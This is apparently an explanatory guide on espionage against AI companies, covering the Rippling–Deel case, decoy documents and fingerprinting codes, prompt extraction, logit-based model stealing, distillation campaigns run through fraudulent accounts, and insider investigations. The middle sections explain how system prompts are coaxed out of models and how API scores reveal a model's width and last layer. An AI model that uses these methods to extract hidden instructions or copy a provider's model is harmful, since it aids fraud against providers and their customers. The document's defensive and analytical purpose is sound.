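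Within hours, Rippling says, O'Brien searched for the channel for the first time. According to the part of the complaint reproduced in The Tech Sales Newsletter's *Corporate espionage is a "growth hack"*, only those three people and Rippling's investigators knew about the letter or the channel. O'Brien later wrote, as quoted by CTech, "I ran the search immediately and started looking at the results." Minutes after the search, by his account, a message from Alex Bouaziz made clear that Deel had recognised the trap.

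If Rippling is right about who knew the channel name, the timing is strong evidence that the name reached O'Brien from one of the three recipients. It doesn't show which one, or prove that anyone paid O'Brien. Rippling could have identified whose copy he was acting on by putting a different channel name in each letter, as long as the recipients didn't compare letters.

The man had also previewed thousands of channels, so he might have found this one on his own. Rippling could have made that explanation easier to test by creating 19 similar empty channels that no letter mentioned. Someone browsing at random would then have had a 5% chance of opening the named channel before the other 19.

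### The court cases

The High Court ordered O'Brien to hand over his devices. When a court-appointed solicitor came to the Dublin office on March 14, 2025, O'Brien locked himself in a bathroom and then left with his phone. He later said he had destroyed it with an axe on the instructions of a Deel lawyer. The judge decided not to punish him for breaking the court's orders, according to The Irish Times' *Rippling spy who destroyed phone with axe avoids court sanction* (2025). By then he had agreed to cooperate with Rippling.

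Deel argued that O'Brien made the statement under "extreme duress" and that it was full of falsehoods (Claims Journal, 2025). Deel describes him as a whistleblower who had told the authorities about Rippling's alleged breaches of sanctions on Russia. O'Brien says those reports were false and that a Deel lawyer directed him to make them.

In a later filing, Deel admitted the $6,000 payment but called it one-time help with living expenses, according to CTech's *Fresh court documents show Deel admitted $6K payment, rejecting Rippling spy allegations*. Deel said O'Brien had shared material, but that its executives didn't read most of it and considered none of it sensitive. It also pointed out that O'Brien's agreements with Rippling gave him money and legal protection.

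The later payments are also in dispute. According to Rippling's *Deel admits it paid spy in new defense*, Deel says a watch dealer paid O'Brien for finding watches to buy. Rippling doubts that the dealer happened to pay the same monthly amount.

O'Brien has admitted lying to a court, so it helps Rippling to have evidence that doesn't depend on his word. The letter is dated, and the log shows when the search was made. Deel can still question how Rippling kept those records.

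Judge Charles Breyer let Rippling's racketeering and trade secret claims proceed in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Rippling to Advance Corporate Espionage Suit Against Deel* (2026). At that stage, a judge decides only whether the allegations, if true, would support the claims.

Deel's counterclaims alleged that Rippling had pressured O'Brien into telling a false story, misled customers in its advertising and used the web address deal.com to divert visitors. On September 25, Breyer sent the most serious counterclaims to private arbitration, let some of the advertising claims continue and dismissed the web address claims, though Deel may revise them. He also refused to bar O'Brien's testimony (Stan, 2026, *Deel loses bid to bar key witness in Rippling spy case*).

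Ireland's High Court removed Alex Bouaziz and two Deel lawyers from the case there in March 2026 because it should not have added them. Deel remains a defendant, according to The Echo's *Three executives removed from High Court case over alleged trade secrets*. Rippling had already dropped its claim against O'Brien.

The US Justice Department has also opened a criminal investigation. The Currency's *US Justice Department opens criminal probe into Silicon Valley spy allegations* carries a *Wall Street Journal* report that a federal prosecutor had sent grand-jury subpoenas. According to CTech, Deel said it wasn't aware of any criminal investigation. No charges have become public.

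### What carries over to AI companies

O'Brien allegedly targeted the sales pipeline and prices, which any AI company with business customers also has. This information was valuable because a rival could act on it quickly. In *New Evidence Shows Deel CEO Alex Bouaziz and Top Leadership Personally Directed* (2025), Rippling alleges that O'Brien opened a channel containing one prospect's details on November 6, 2024, and that Alex Bouaziz messaged the prospect that afternoon. An AI company could test for this kind of theft by adding an invented prospect to its pipeline and seeing whether a rival contacts it.

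Searches for a competitor's name would be a weaker signal in an AI research team, whose members compare their models with rivals' models every day. A search for an unannounced project that the person doesn't work on would be more suspicious. Rippling also knew where to send its letter, but a company that suspects a foreign intelligence service has nobody to write to, so it would have to plant different decoys where different suspects might look.

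### Marking each copy

Once a real document has reached a competitor, it is too late to plant a decoy. But if the company marked the document by slightly altering each recipient's copy, it may still be able to tell whose copy leaked. Elon Musk said in 2022 that Tesla had once found a leaker by sending staff emails that looked identical but had either one or two spaces after each sentence.

A mark is a place where a copy can vary in two ways, such as the choice between "start" and "begin" or the order of two items in a list. Each mark doubles the number of possible versions. Giving each of 5,000 staff a different version takes 13 marks, since 12 give only 4,096 versions and 13 give 8,192. A compartment of 40 people needs only six marks, which give 64 versions.

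A leaked extract may contain only some of the marks, and six of the 13 would narrow 5,000 people to about 78. Misreading one mark can be worse, because 61% of the 8,192 possible versions are assigned to employees, so the wrong pattern will often point to an innocent person. Using 26 marks gives about 67 million versions, and only about one random pattern in 13,000 would match an employee's copy.

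A mark in a leaked document identifies whose copy it was, but not who took it. The recipient may have left it on a printer, or an outsider may have taken over the recipient's account. Shared files are harder to mark because everyone normally opens the same one, so the company needs software that produces a separate copy for each reader.

### When recipients compare copies

Two recipients who compare their copies can see which marks differ. With 13 marks, six or seven will differ on average. If six do, the recipients can choose either wording at each of those places and produce 2⁶ = 64 versions. Two of these are their own, and about 38 of the other 62 belong to innocent colleagues. If they leak one of those 38, the company might accuse somebody who leaked nothing.

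More marks make the thieves easier to identify. Suppose the company sets 200 marks at random in each copy of a document. An innocent person's copy will match the leaked version at about 100 of them. The two thieves' copies agree with each other at about 100 marks, and the leaked version matches both copies there. At each of the remaining marks it matches one thief's copy or the other, so at least one of the two matches it at about 150 marks or more. If the company suspects only people whose copies match at 135 or more, the chance of suspecting anyone innocent among 5,000 staff is about 0.2%.

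This would fit in a 10,000-word product plan, at one mark every 50 words, but not in an 800-word summary of a model's design. It also fails against larger groups, because three people can combine their copies into one that matches each of theirs at only about half the marks, as it would match an innocent person's copy.

Dan Boneh and James Shaw designed a code for larger groups in *Collusion-Secure Fingerprinting for Digital Data* (1998). They assume that thieves can find and alter a mark only where their copies differ. In the basic version, the company arranges the marks in blocks and hides which mark belongs to which block. Any two neighbouring blocks carry different marks in only one recipient's copy. If the marks in those blocks differ greatly in the leaked version, that recipient almost certainly took part.

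Gábor Tardos found a much shorter code in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes* (2008). It makes one wording rarer than the other, by a secret random amount that differs from mark to mark. Matching the leaked copy on a rare wording then counts for more than matching it on a common one. The number of marks needed is about

100 × c² × ln(n/ε)

Here c is the number of people who compare copies, n is the number of recipients and ε is the accepted chance of accusing anyone innocent. For n = 5,000 and ε = 0.1%, the formulas in the two papers give these lengths.

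| People comparing copies | Marks with Boneh and Shaw's code | Marks with Tardos's code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | About 87,000 | About 6,200 |
| 3 | About 510,000 | About 13,900 |
| 5 | About 4.6 million | About 38,600 |

Both codes need far more than 200 marks for two people, partly because their guarantees hold for groups of any size. Tardos also proved that the code's length has to grow with the square of the group's size. In *Optimal Symmetric Tardos Traitor Tracing Schemes* (2014), Thijs Laarhoven and Benne de Weger cut the length to about 5% of his figure for large groups, but the saving is smaller for small groups.

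To work against three people acting together, Tardos's original code needs more marks than the product plan has words. Model weights have enough room, since a company could very slightly change 38,600 of a trillion numbers without affecting the answers. However, compressing the model to make it cheaper to run could erase these changes. For ordinary documents, it is more practical to keep compartments small and accept that marks work best against someone acting alone.

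### Rewriting by AI

An AI model can rewrite a document in seconds, removing marks hidden in extra spaces and most of those hidden in the choice of synonyms. Researchers have tried to make wording marks that survive this. In *Robust Multi-bit Text Watermark with LLM-based Paraphrasers* (2025), Xiaojun Xu, Jinghan Jia and colleagues trained two language models to rewrite sentences in slightly different ways. The choice of model for each sentence hides one bit, a 0 or a 1, which a trained detector can read. The detector still read the marks well after the researchers replaced words or had another model paraphrase the sentences.

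But a thief may use a model trained to remove marks. Abdulrahman Diaa, Toluwani Aremu and Nils Lukas built such models for *Optimizing Adaptive Attacks against Watermarks for Language Models* (2025) and evaded every marking method they tested. Those methods mark text as a model generates it, so the result may not apply exactly to marked company documents, but it is still a good reason not to rely on wording alone.

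Marks placed in facts survive rewriting better, because changing the facts makes the document less useful to a rival. One copy of a plan might put an internal review on March 12 and another on March 13. With six such details, each with two versions, a company could give each of the 40 members of a compartment a different copy. A short summary might keep only two of the details, but those would still narrow the list to about ten people.

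Invented facts can even survive in a competitor's model. In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025), Xinyue Cui, Johnny Tian-Zheng Wei and colleagues added passages about fictitious things to a model's training data. The model learned the invented details, kept them through further training and revealed them when asked. If a rival trained a model on stolen documents, the owner might detect the theft by asking the model about an invented project described in them. The model would need to have seen the details often enough to remember them, so one mention in one file probably wouldn't be enough.

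### What can go wrong

Honest colleagues may believe a false document. A salesperson could quote an invented discount to a customer, and a researcher could spend a week testing an invented training method. The company's AI assistant makes this more likely, because it may find a decoy and repeat its contents in an answer to an ordinary question. Leaving decoys out of the assistant's index prevents this, but then the company can't use them to detect a thief who searches through the assistant.

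An empty channel avoids the problem because it contains nothing false. If a decoy needs content, the company can describe a cancelled project or an outdated price that nobody would act on. Changing facts to mark copies of a document requires the same care. A review date that is off by a day may do no harm, but a wrong safety limit or contract price could do a great deal of harm. The document's owner should approve every variation.

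Staff may also resent being tested. In December 2020, the web company GoDaddy sent its employees a fake email promising a $650 holiday bonus, to see who would click on it. About 500 people failed the test, and GoDaddy apologised after the story became public. A decoy left for a thief to find is less insulting, but employees may still feel deceived if they learn about it from a colleague's dismissal. A company can state in its written policy that it uses decoys and marked copies, without revealing where they are, which also discourages some theft.

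A suspect may claim entrapment. In US criminal law, that defence applies when government agents persuade someone to commit a crime they weren't already prepared to commit. A company that leaves a false file on a server is acting as a private party and only provides an opportunity. The defence becomes more plausible if the company is working with the FBI and a manager urges the employee to open the file or offers money for it.

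A decoy also contains no real trade secret, so taking it may not count as stealing one. Prosecutors can still charge attempted theft. In *United States v. Hsu* (1998), which began with an FBI sting over a cancer drug, a federal appeals court ruled that an attempt charge doesn't require proof that a real secret was involved. But prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended to steal one, and opening a single decoy is rarely enough to show that.

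## Competitors who pose as customers

A rival that buys access to an AI company's product can learn from it without recruiting anyone or breaking into the company's systems. It may want to copy the model's abilities, work out facts about its design, or obtain hidden instructions and private prices. It can learn about a discount from one careless answer, and the size of part of the model from a few thousand answers. Copying the model's abilities takes far more questions, and the campaigns AI companies reported in 2026 ranged from about 100,000 questions to more than 150 million. A large campaign leaves more evidence, but the rival can spread the questions over thousands of accounts.

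### Hidden instructions and private prices

A business that builds a product on a language model usually writes a system prompt, hidden text that the model reads before each conversation. The prompt might set the product's tone, list the model's tools and name subjects to avoid. Customers can sometimes get the model to repeat this text. In February 2023 a Stanford student, Kevin Liu, got Microsoft's new Bing chatbot to reveal its instructions, including its code name, Sydney. Yiming Zhang, Nicholas Carlini and Daphne Ippolito tested many models for *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2024) and found that simple requests often worked.

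A filter can block answers that contain the system prompt, but the model may still reveal its content in other words. It is safer to leave out anything that would do harm if a rival read it. Anthropic has published the system prompts of its Claude apps since 2024.

If a sales chatbot can read the whole price file, a patient customer may get it to reveal the lowest price staff are allowed to accept. The company should give the chatbot only the standard prices and the logged-in customer's discount. A rival can also ask the sales team for a quote in the name of an invented business, so staff should check that a buyer exists before offering anything below the list price. These checks won't keep every quote from rivals, because real customers often show one supplier's quote to another to get a better deal.

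### What the answers reveal about a model's design

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a list of numbers that represents the text so far. The length of this list is the model's hidden dimension, or width. The last layer turns the list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, which usually contains tens of thousands of tokens. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed how to calculate the width from these scores.

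A toy model with a width of two and a vocabulary of five tokens gives five scores in each answer, but it has only two numbers to vary, so every answer is a mixture of the same two lists of five scores. An observer who has seen two different mixtures can produce all later ones by combining them. In a model with a width of 2,048, the first 2,048 answers normally each add something new and later ones don't, so counting the answers that add something new gives the width.

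Carlini and colleagues checked this on six models whose widths were public. The average count was within one of the true width for five of them. For GPT-2 Small it was 757 instead of 768, because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions. For under $20, they then found the widths of two older OpenAI models, ada (1,024) and babbage (2,048), and extracted the whole last layer, apart from an ambiguity that no method can remove. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo for under $200, and estimated that extracting its last layer would cost less than $2,000.

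OpenAI's and Google's interfaces returned probabilities for the few most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers combined these features to work out the scores the companies didn't provide. They told both companies, which changed their interfaces to prevent the method or make it more expensive. One simple remedy is to return no probabilities when a customer has adjusted the scores.

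The width helps a rival estimate a model's total size, but the last layer alone is of little use. In a trillion-parameter model with a width of 16,000 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that layer would contain 1.6 billion parameters, or 0.16% of the total.

In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026) suggests why nobody has extended the method to deeper layers. In a small test model, about 87% of the parameters in one part of an inner layer could vary without changing any answer, so no number of questions would reveal them. Khilar also found that adding random noise to the scores blurred the last layer, but the width was still recoverable at the highest noise level tested. A provider that wants to hide the width should therefore withhold the scores instead of adding noise to them. Khilar's model had a width of only 64, so the exact figures may not apply to commercial models.

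The same property can help an owner identify its own model. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Matthew Finlayson, Xiang Ren and Swabha Swayamdipta, 2024) found that a full set of scores can reveal which model produced it. If a rival's service returned full scores, the owner could use them to check whether the service was running stolen weights.

None of this work recovers a training method or the choice of training data. A rival who wants those would still learn much more from an employee.

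### Copying abilities by distillation

A rival can distill a competitor's model by training its own model on the answers. It can also have the competitor's model write practice tasks or grade its own model's attempts. The most valuable material is often the reasoning a model writes before its answer, because another model can learn the steps from it. Providers therefore tend to show customers only a summary.

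Distillation can be cheap compared with research. A rival that collected 16 million answers of 1,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, would pay $240,000, which is less than many AI engineers earn in a year.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

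The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. Over three months, that would be about seven a day, fewer than many honest customers send in an hour. But Moonshot allegedly used only "hundreds" of accounts, which would mean that each averaged more than 3,400 exchanges.

Anthropic's competitors have made similar complaints. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that it had seen signs of distillation by DeepSeek. Google's threat intelligence group reported in February 2026 that one campaign had used more than 100,000 prompts to try to obtain Gemini's reasoning. The group also said that companies and researchers around the world had tried to copy Google's models, so defenders shouldn't assume that every rival who does this is Chinese.

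Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes much larger campaigns. The periods in the table differ, so the daily averages are easier to compare than the totals.

| Accused company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
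| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

At its peak, Alibaba's campaign allegedly sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. A customer running AI agents might send that many, but thousands of such customers appearing together would be surprising. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Alibaba didn't immediately respond to the accusation.

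Some accounts were much less active. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 accounts. If it spread the requests evenly, each account sent fewer than six a day. The customers thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model, but Moonshot allegedly gave them Claude's answers and kept at least some of those answers for training.

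Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of the same practice. In one case, an employee of a Chinese technology company apparently gave DeepSeek the full specifications of an important AI programme, and DeepSeek sent them on to Anthropic. A company whose staff use an outside AI service should therefore find out whether the service forwards their questions, and to whom.

### The US advisory and the replies

In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, promised to share intelligence with US companies about distillation campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The trade magazine Security Management reports that the White House also planned to help companies coordinate their defences and develop best practices.

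On September 8 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They describe distillation as the core of the companies' strategy.

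The dates in the advisory's account of DeepSeek are inconsistent. The account covers late 2024 to mid-2025 and lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, months before either of those models existed. DeepSeek might have used them to train later versions of V3, but not by mid-2025. The error doesn't disprove the accusation, but it is a reason to be cautious about the advisory's other details.

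DeepSeek's researchers had already answered part of the charge in material published with their 2025 *Nature* paper on R1. They said they hadn't deliberately trained on OpenAI's output, although some web pages in their training data contained it. China's foreign ministry responded to the advisory by telling the US to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation ahead of planned talks* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai didn't immediately respond to ABC's questions.

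Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's attributions because the company hasn't released the underlying records. Anthropic says it matched request data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and the timing of MiniMax's traffic to that company's published product plans. Such matches could be strong evidence, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter and used its February account to argue for export controls on chips.

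### Finding a group of accounts

A baseline for each account, like the one a company keeps for each employee, may miss a campaign spread over thousands of accounts. The provider also has to look for links between accounts, starting with shared payment details, network addresses, working times and wording.

Suppose a provider has 300 accounts that each send about 40 questions a day. Most questions from each account are about one specialist subject, such as tax law or protein chemistry. Each account is used during ordinary working hours, though the hours differ as they would between time zones. Twelve payment cards pay for 25 accounts each, which would be normal for small firms buying access for their staff.

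The software first links the accounts that share a card, which gives 12 sets of 25. It then joins the 12 sets into one group because accounts from different sets often use the same network address within minutes of each other. An analyst compares the group with 300 customers chosen at random.

| Measure | One account in the group | 300 random customers | The whole group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
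| Questions per day | 40 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Main subjects | One | Programming for about 100 customers, with nobody on many other subjects | 60 subjects, with four to six accounts on each |
| Questions per hour | 0 to 10 | 100 at night, 900 in the afternoon | 495 to 505 at any hour |

The group covers its 60 subjects far too evenly, with four to six customers on every one. If 300 customers each picked a subject at random, only about half the subjects would have four to six customers. Real customers would be spread much less evenly than that, because many more people need help with programming than with Roman law.

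The timing is also too regular. If questions arrived at random at a steady average of 500 an hour, the hourly total would typically vary by about 22 in either direction. A variation of only five suggests that a program is distributing a fixed amount of work. In February, Anthropic reported this sort of coordination in DeepSeek's traffic, along with shared payment methods. The invented group would collect more than a million answers in three months, although no single account looks strange.

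Links between accounts can also arise by chance. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so a coincidence that affects one pair in a billion would still link 500 pairs. A provider should therefore look for several kinds of link and give more weight to rare ones. Two accounts that share a payment card probably have some connection, but two that share a university's network may belong to students who have never met.

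Similar wording is another useful way to link accounts. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Any analyst might write this once, but in the campaigns, variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and for personal subscriptions with the traffic of a large business. They also advise providers to compare records with each other and with the cloud companies and resellers that carry their traffic. This could help in cases like the one Anthropic describes, in which Zhipu allegedly had another US company's model solve cybersecurity problems and used Claude mainly to grade the solutions. Neither provider would have seen the whole campaign in its own logs.

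Some distillers are harder to tell apart from ordinary customers. The conversations that Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi allegedly sent to Claude came from real users, so the wording and subjects would have varied naturally. One proxy service, which resells access to people who can't buy it directly, mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers across more than 20,000 accounts. Other campaigns used keys stolen from legitimate customers, so if a customer's traffic suddenly changes, the provider should contact them and replace the key before treating them as a thief.

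A rival may not need any accounts to collect a model's outputs. Anthropic says the Chinese company SenseTime bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from data vendors, who had obtained them from intermediaries such as routing services. The model provider's logs would show only the original users. The provider can forbid its resellers to sell transcripts, but that won't stop resellers it doesn't know about.

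When a provider finds a group of accounts run by a rival, closing a few immediately may show the rival which ones look suspicious, but waiting to map the whole group lets the rival collect more answers. Alibaba allegedly had a second pool of accounts ready when Anthropic banned the first pool of nearly 5,000. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind suspicious accounts and act against all of them together. It also requires some customers to prove their identity.

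### Honest customers who look suspicious

A legitimate reseller may send thousands of customers' questions through a few accounts, from one network, at all hours. The questions will cover many subjects, but usually in uneven proportions that reflect the public's interests. The provider can require resellers to register and to give each customer a separate identifier, which also helps the provider find a distiller among the reseller's customers.

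People who build benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, resemble distillers more closely. They deliberately spread their questions evenly across subjects, reuse the same wording and often start testing within hours of a new model's release. MMLU, a well-known benchmark, has about 14,000 test questions on 57 subjects. Distillers may react just as fast. In February Anthropic said MiniMax had moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

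A benchmark run ends when the model has answered each question, perhaps several times. A distiller usually wants new questions and long answers, and has no reason to stop at 14,000. This difference won't always identify a distiller, because some researchers also need large amounts of model output. Carlini and colleagues sent thousands of unusual queries to commercial models and got OpenAI's approval before extracting the last layers of its models. A programme that grants such approval lets honest researchers identify themselves easily. Rivals will try to join it too. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational, security research and start-up accounts because distillers often exploited such accounts.

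Location is a poor way to identify competitors who pose as customers. Most of the accounts in Moonshot's network appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, where Anthropic has many legitimate customers.

False positives also affect what a provider should do after an alarm. NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering answers to suspected distillers to make the answers less useful for training. This could work well against a real distiller, who might not notice for months. But a researcher who unknowingly got worse answers could publish wrong results, and a business could make bad decisions. When there is any real doubt, asking for proof of identity or openly blocking the account seems better, because an honest customer can then object.

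Marking answers avoids some of this harm. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Tom Sander, Pierre Fernandez and colleagues showed that training on text with a hidden statistical pattern leaves detectable traces in the new model, even when only 5% of the text carries the pattern. A provider could put such a pattern in every customer's answers without making them noticeably worse, although a rival might weaken it by rewriting the answers before training.

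### Theft, breach of contract or normal practice

Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins. AI companies routinely distil their large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate training method and uses "illicit distillation" for covert, industrial-scale copying without permission.

China's commerce ministry rejects that distinction. It says that distillation is a neutral technique used around the world, including by US companies, and that the accusations lack a legal basis (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry accused the US of a double standard and threatened countermeasures. Critics of the AI companies make a related complaint because these companies trained their models on other people's writing, often without permission. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle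 a lawsuit over its use of pirated books.

The ministry is right that the technique is neutral, but that doesn't refute the accusations about false identities, stolen payment cards and stolen keys. Using a stolen card is a crime whatever the buyer does with the product, so if Anthropic's account is accurate, that part of the conduct is fraud.

Using the answers to build a competing model is also a fairly clear breach of contract when the customer has accepted terms that forbid it. The provider can close the account and sue. But it may not know who really opened the account, and collecting damages from a company in China would be difficult.

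Whether distillation is trade secret theft is much less certain, since the provider sold the answers. The strongest precedent for the provider may be *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), about a rival that used a program to copy millions of insurance quotes from a public website. Anyone could look up one quote, but a federal appeals court held that taking so many could still misappropriate the secret database behind them. An AI company could argue that millions of answers reveal the secret abilities of its model in the same way. But Compulife's quotes came straight from its database, while a model's answers aren't copies of its weights. Copyright may not help either, because the US Copyright Office generally doesn't consider AI-written text protected unless a human had enough control over it.

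The type of legal claim affects which records the company should keep. For breach of contract, it needs the terms each account accepted and records of how the account was later used. For fraud, it needs the payment and identity records. In a trade secret claim, "the model's abilities" is probably too vague a description of what the rival took.

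## Investigating a suspicion and proving the theft

If the engineer who keeps reading chip documents opens the decoy, the company has good reason to investigate. It still can't prove theft, and a clumsy question could warn a thief or damage an honest person's career. It should therefore secure the records before speaking to the engineer.

### Preserving the evidence

The company first turns off automatic deletion for the engineer's email, chat and access logs, and copies them to storage that the engineer can't reach. If it can get the work laptop without arousing suspicion, a specialist copies the whole disk and calculates a hash of the copy, a long number that would change if even one bit of the copy changed. Anyone can later recalculate the hash to check that the copy is intact. The company also records who handled the laptop and when, because a defence lawyer will ask.

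Well-meaning staff can spoil this evidence. An IT worker who looks through the original laptop may change the dates that show when somebody last opened each file. Some companies also wipe a departing employee's laptop and give it to someone new within days. A company can cheaply store the laptops of employees who leave its most sensitive compartments for a year, since a compartment of 40 people with 15% annual turnover would have only six laptops to store.

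Google made a different mistake with Linwei Ding. It suspended his network access without locking his work laptop, which warned him while he could still delete evidence. The suspension came about an hour after Google heard of his presentation in Beijing, according to The Wire China, which followed his trial. At 7:30 the next morning he entered the office with a guest badge and tried repeatedly to log in. Half an hour later he deleted thousands of PDF files from the laptop and emptied the trash, and Google didn't lock the laptop for another half hour. Google's logs recorded the deletions, so he probably gained little, but a company should lock the laptop and the account at the same time.

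### Testing the innocent explanations

An investigator who looks only for signs of guilt will usually find some. It is better to list the possible explanations early and decide what evidence would support each.

| Explanation for the chip documents | Evidence that would support it |
| --- | --- |
| The engineer hopes to join the chip team | An internal application or a talk with that team's manager before the first alarm |
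| A colleague asked for help | A message with the request, and documents that match it |
| An outsider is using the account | Activity from two machines at once, or while the engineer was on a plane |
| An AI agent opened the files | The agent's identity in the log, and an instruction about some other task |
| The engineer is documenting a danger or a crime | Documents that all concern one problem |
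| The engineer is stealing for a rival | Copies in a personal account, or an undeclared job at a chip company |

A fact helps only if it is more likely under one explanation than another. Reading late at night fits nearly all of these explanations. An undeclared job at a chip company fits theft much better than the rest, though an honest person might also have handled a side business badly.

Google's first inquiry into Ding failed at this step. In early December 2023, its security staff noticed that he had uploaded 66 files, some with information about other employees, and thought he might be planning to leave and recruit colleagues. Bradley Fuller, a senior investigator, asked him on a video call whether he was leaving. Ding said no and signed the statement that he had deleted everything. Fuller then closed the case.

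The signed statement was only Ding's word. Fuller testified that the room looked very dark, although it was 9 a.m. in California. Ding was in China, where it was 1 a.m. Yet a colleague scanned Ding's badge at his Google building that same day, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment. Google could have exposed the deception without questioning Ding by comparing the badge record with his laptop's network address. It reviewed the entrance camera's footage only three weeks later.

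An investigator should ask open questions before revealing any evidence. If the interview begins with a list of 12 chip documents, a guilty engineer learns which other thefts the company has missed and can prepare an explanation for the 12 it found.

### Who should know, and when to call a lawyer

At first, the inquiry needs perhaps four people: an investigator, a lawyer, someone from human resources and an administrator who can retrieve logs. None of them should be a close friend or rival of the engineer. They should keep their notes out of the company's AI assistant, because it might reveal the case to anyone who asks about the engineer.

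The engineer's manager may know of an innocent explanation but may also warn the engineer. One compromise is to ask the manager what everyone on the team is working on. If the suspicion leaks anyway, colleagues may avoid an innocent engineer for years. In a very small investigating group, nobody may challenge an investigator who has become convinced too early, so the company can give one member the job of arguing for the engineer.

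Involving a lawyer early helps keep discussions about legal advice confidential in a later lawsuit. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that this protection can cover a company lawyer's interviews with employees, but not the underlying facts. The lawyer should tell the engineer that they represent the company, since an engineer who thinks the lawyer represents them may later try to keep the interview out of court.

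The lawyer also has to stop investigators from breaking the law. The company isn't entitled to log in to the engineer's personal email account, even if the password is saved on the engineer's laptop. In *Pure Power Boot Camp v. Warrior Fitness* (2008), the owner of a fitness business used a saved password to read a former employee's private email, and a federal judge largely barred the business from using what it found.

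### Watching or cutting off access

A company that keeps watching may learn who receives the documents. In the earlier example, a thief who copied five extra documents a day had taken 600 after 120 working days. In two more weeks, the thief would take about 50 more, an increase of 8%. But one of those 50 might be a training recipe, so the company should first remove access to its most valuable material under a plausible pretext, such as a routine review of the whole team's permissions.

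Watching the engineer can drag on, because there is always a chance of learning more. The investigators should set an end date and agree on events that would end it sooner, such as a resignation, a large download or a one-way flight. If the company watches its documents leave for months, a defence lawyer may later argue that it wasn't protecting them. If an outsider has taken over the engineer's account, the company should cut off the account at once.

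### Dismissal, lawsuit or police

The evidence a company needs depends on what it wants to do.

| Step | What the company or prosecutor needs |
| --- | --- |
| Dismiss an employee in most US states | No set level of proof, but the reason can't be discrimination or retaliation |
| Dismiss an employee in Britain | A genuine and reasonable belief after a reasonable investigation |
| Keep a US lawsuit alive at the start | Specific facts that make the claim plausible if true |
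| Get a temporary injunction | A likely win, and likely harm that money can't repair |
| Win a US civil trial | Proof that the claim is more likely true than not |
| Get a criminal conviction | Proof beyond reasonable doubt |

Dismissal is the quickest response, but it doesn't get the files back, and a thief may already have another employer waiting. A civil suit can force people to hand over devices and stop using the documents. The company has three years to bring a federal claim from when it discovered the theft, or should have discovered it with reasonable diligence. A judge can make the company pay the defendant's legal costs if it sued in bad faith, so suing just to discourage staff from leaving is risky.

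Police can search homes and private accounts, which the company can't. But prosecutors then decide what to charge and when, and the authorities' mistakes can keep evidence out of court. FBI agents interviewed Ding without reading him his rights, and he admitted that he took confidential notes for his career. The Wire China reports that the judge ruled the interview inadmissible, so the jury never heard it.

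Criminal cases can take many years. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped its 15-year-old prosecution of the Chinese state-owned Pangang Group. The law firm Sidley writes in *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* that criminal courts are often the hardest and most resource-intensive place to get a result. A company can sue and refer the case to police at the same time, but the accused may then refuse to answer questions in the civil case.

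### Why Ding's secrecy defence failed

Ding's lawyers argued that the documents he copied weren't trade secrets. More than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of them, according to Bloomberg Government. Some carried no confidentiality notice, and some of the information had already appeared in Google's patents. The defence also pointed to a cartoon labelled "Confidential" (Bloomberg Government, *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*, 2026), which makes it hard to argue that staff took the label seriously on a chip design.

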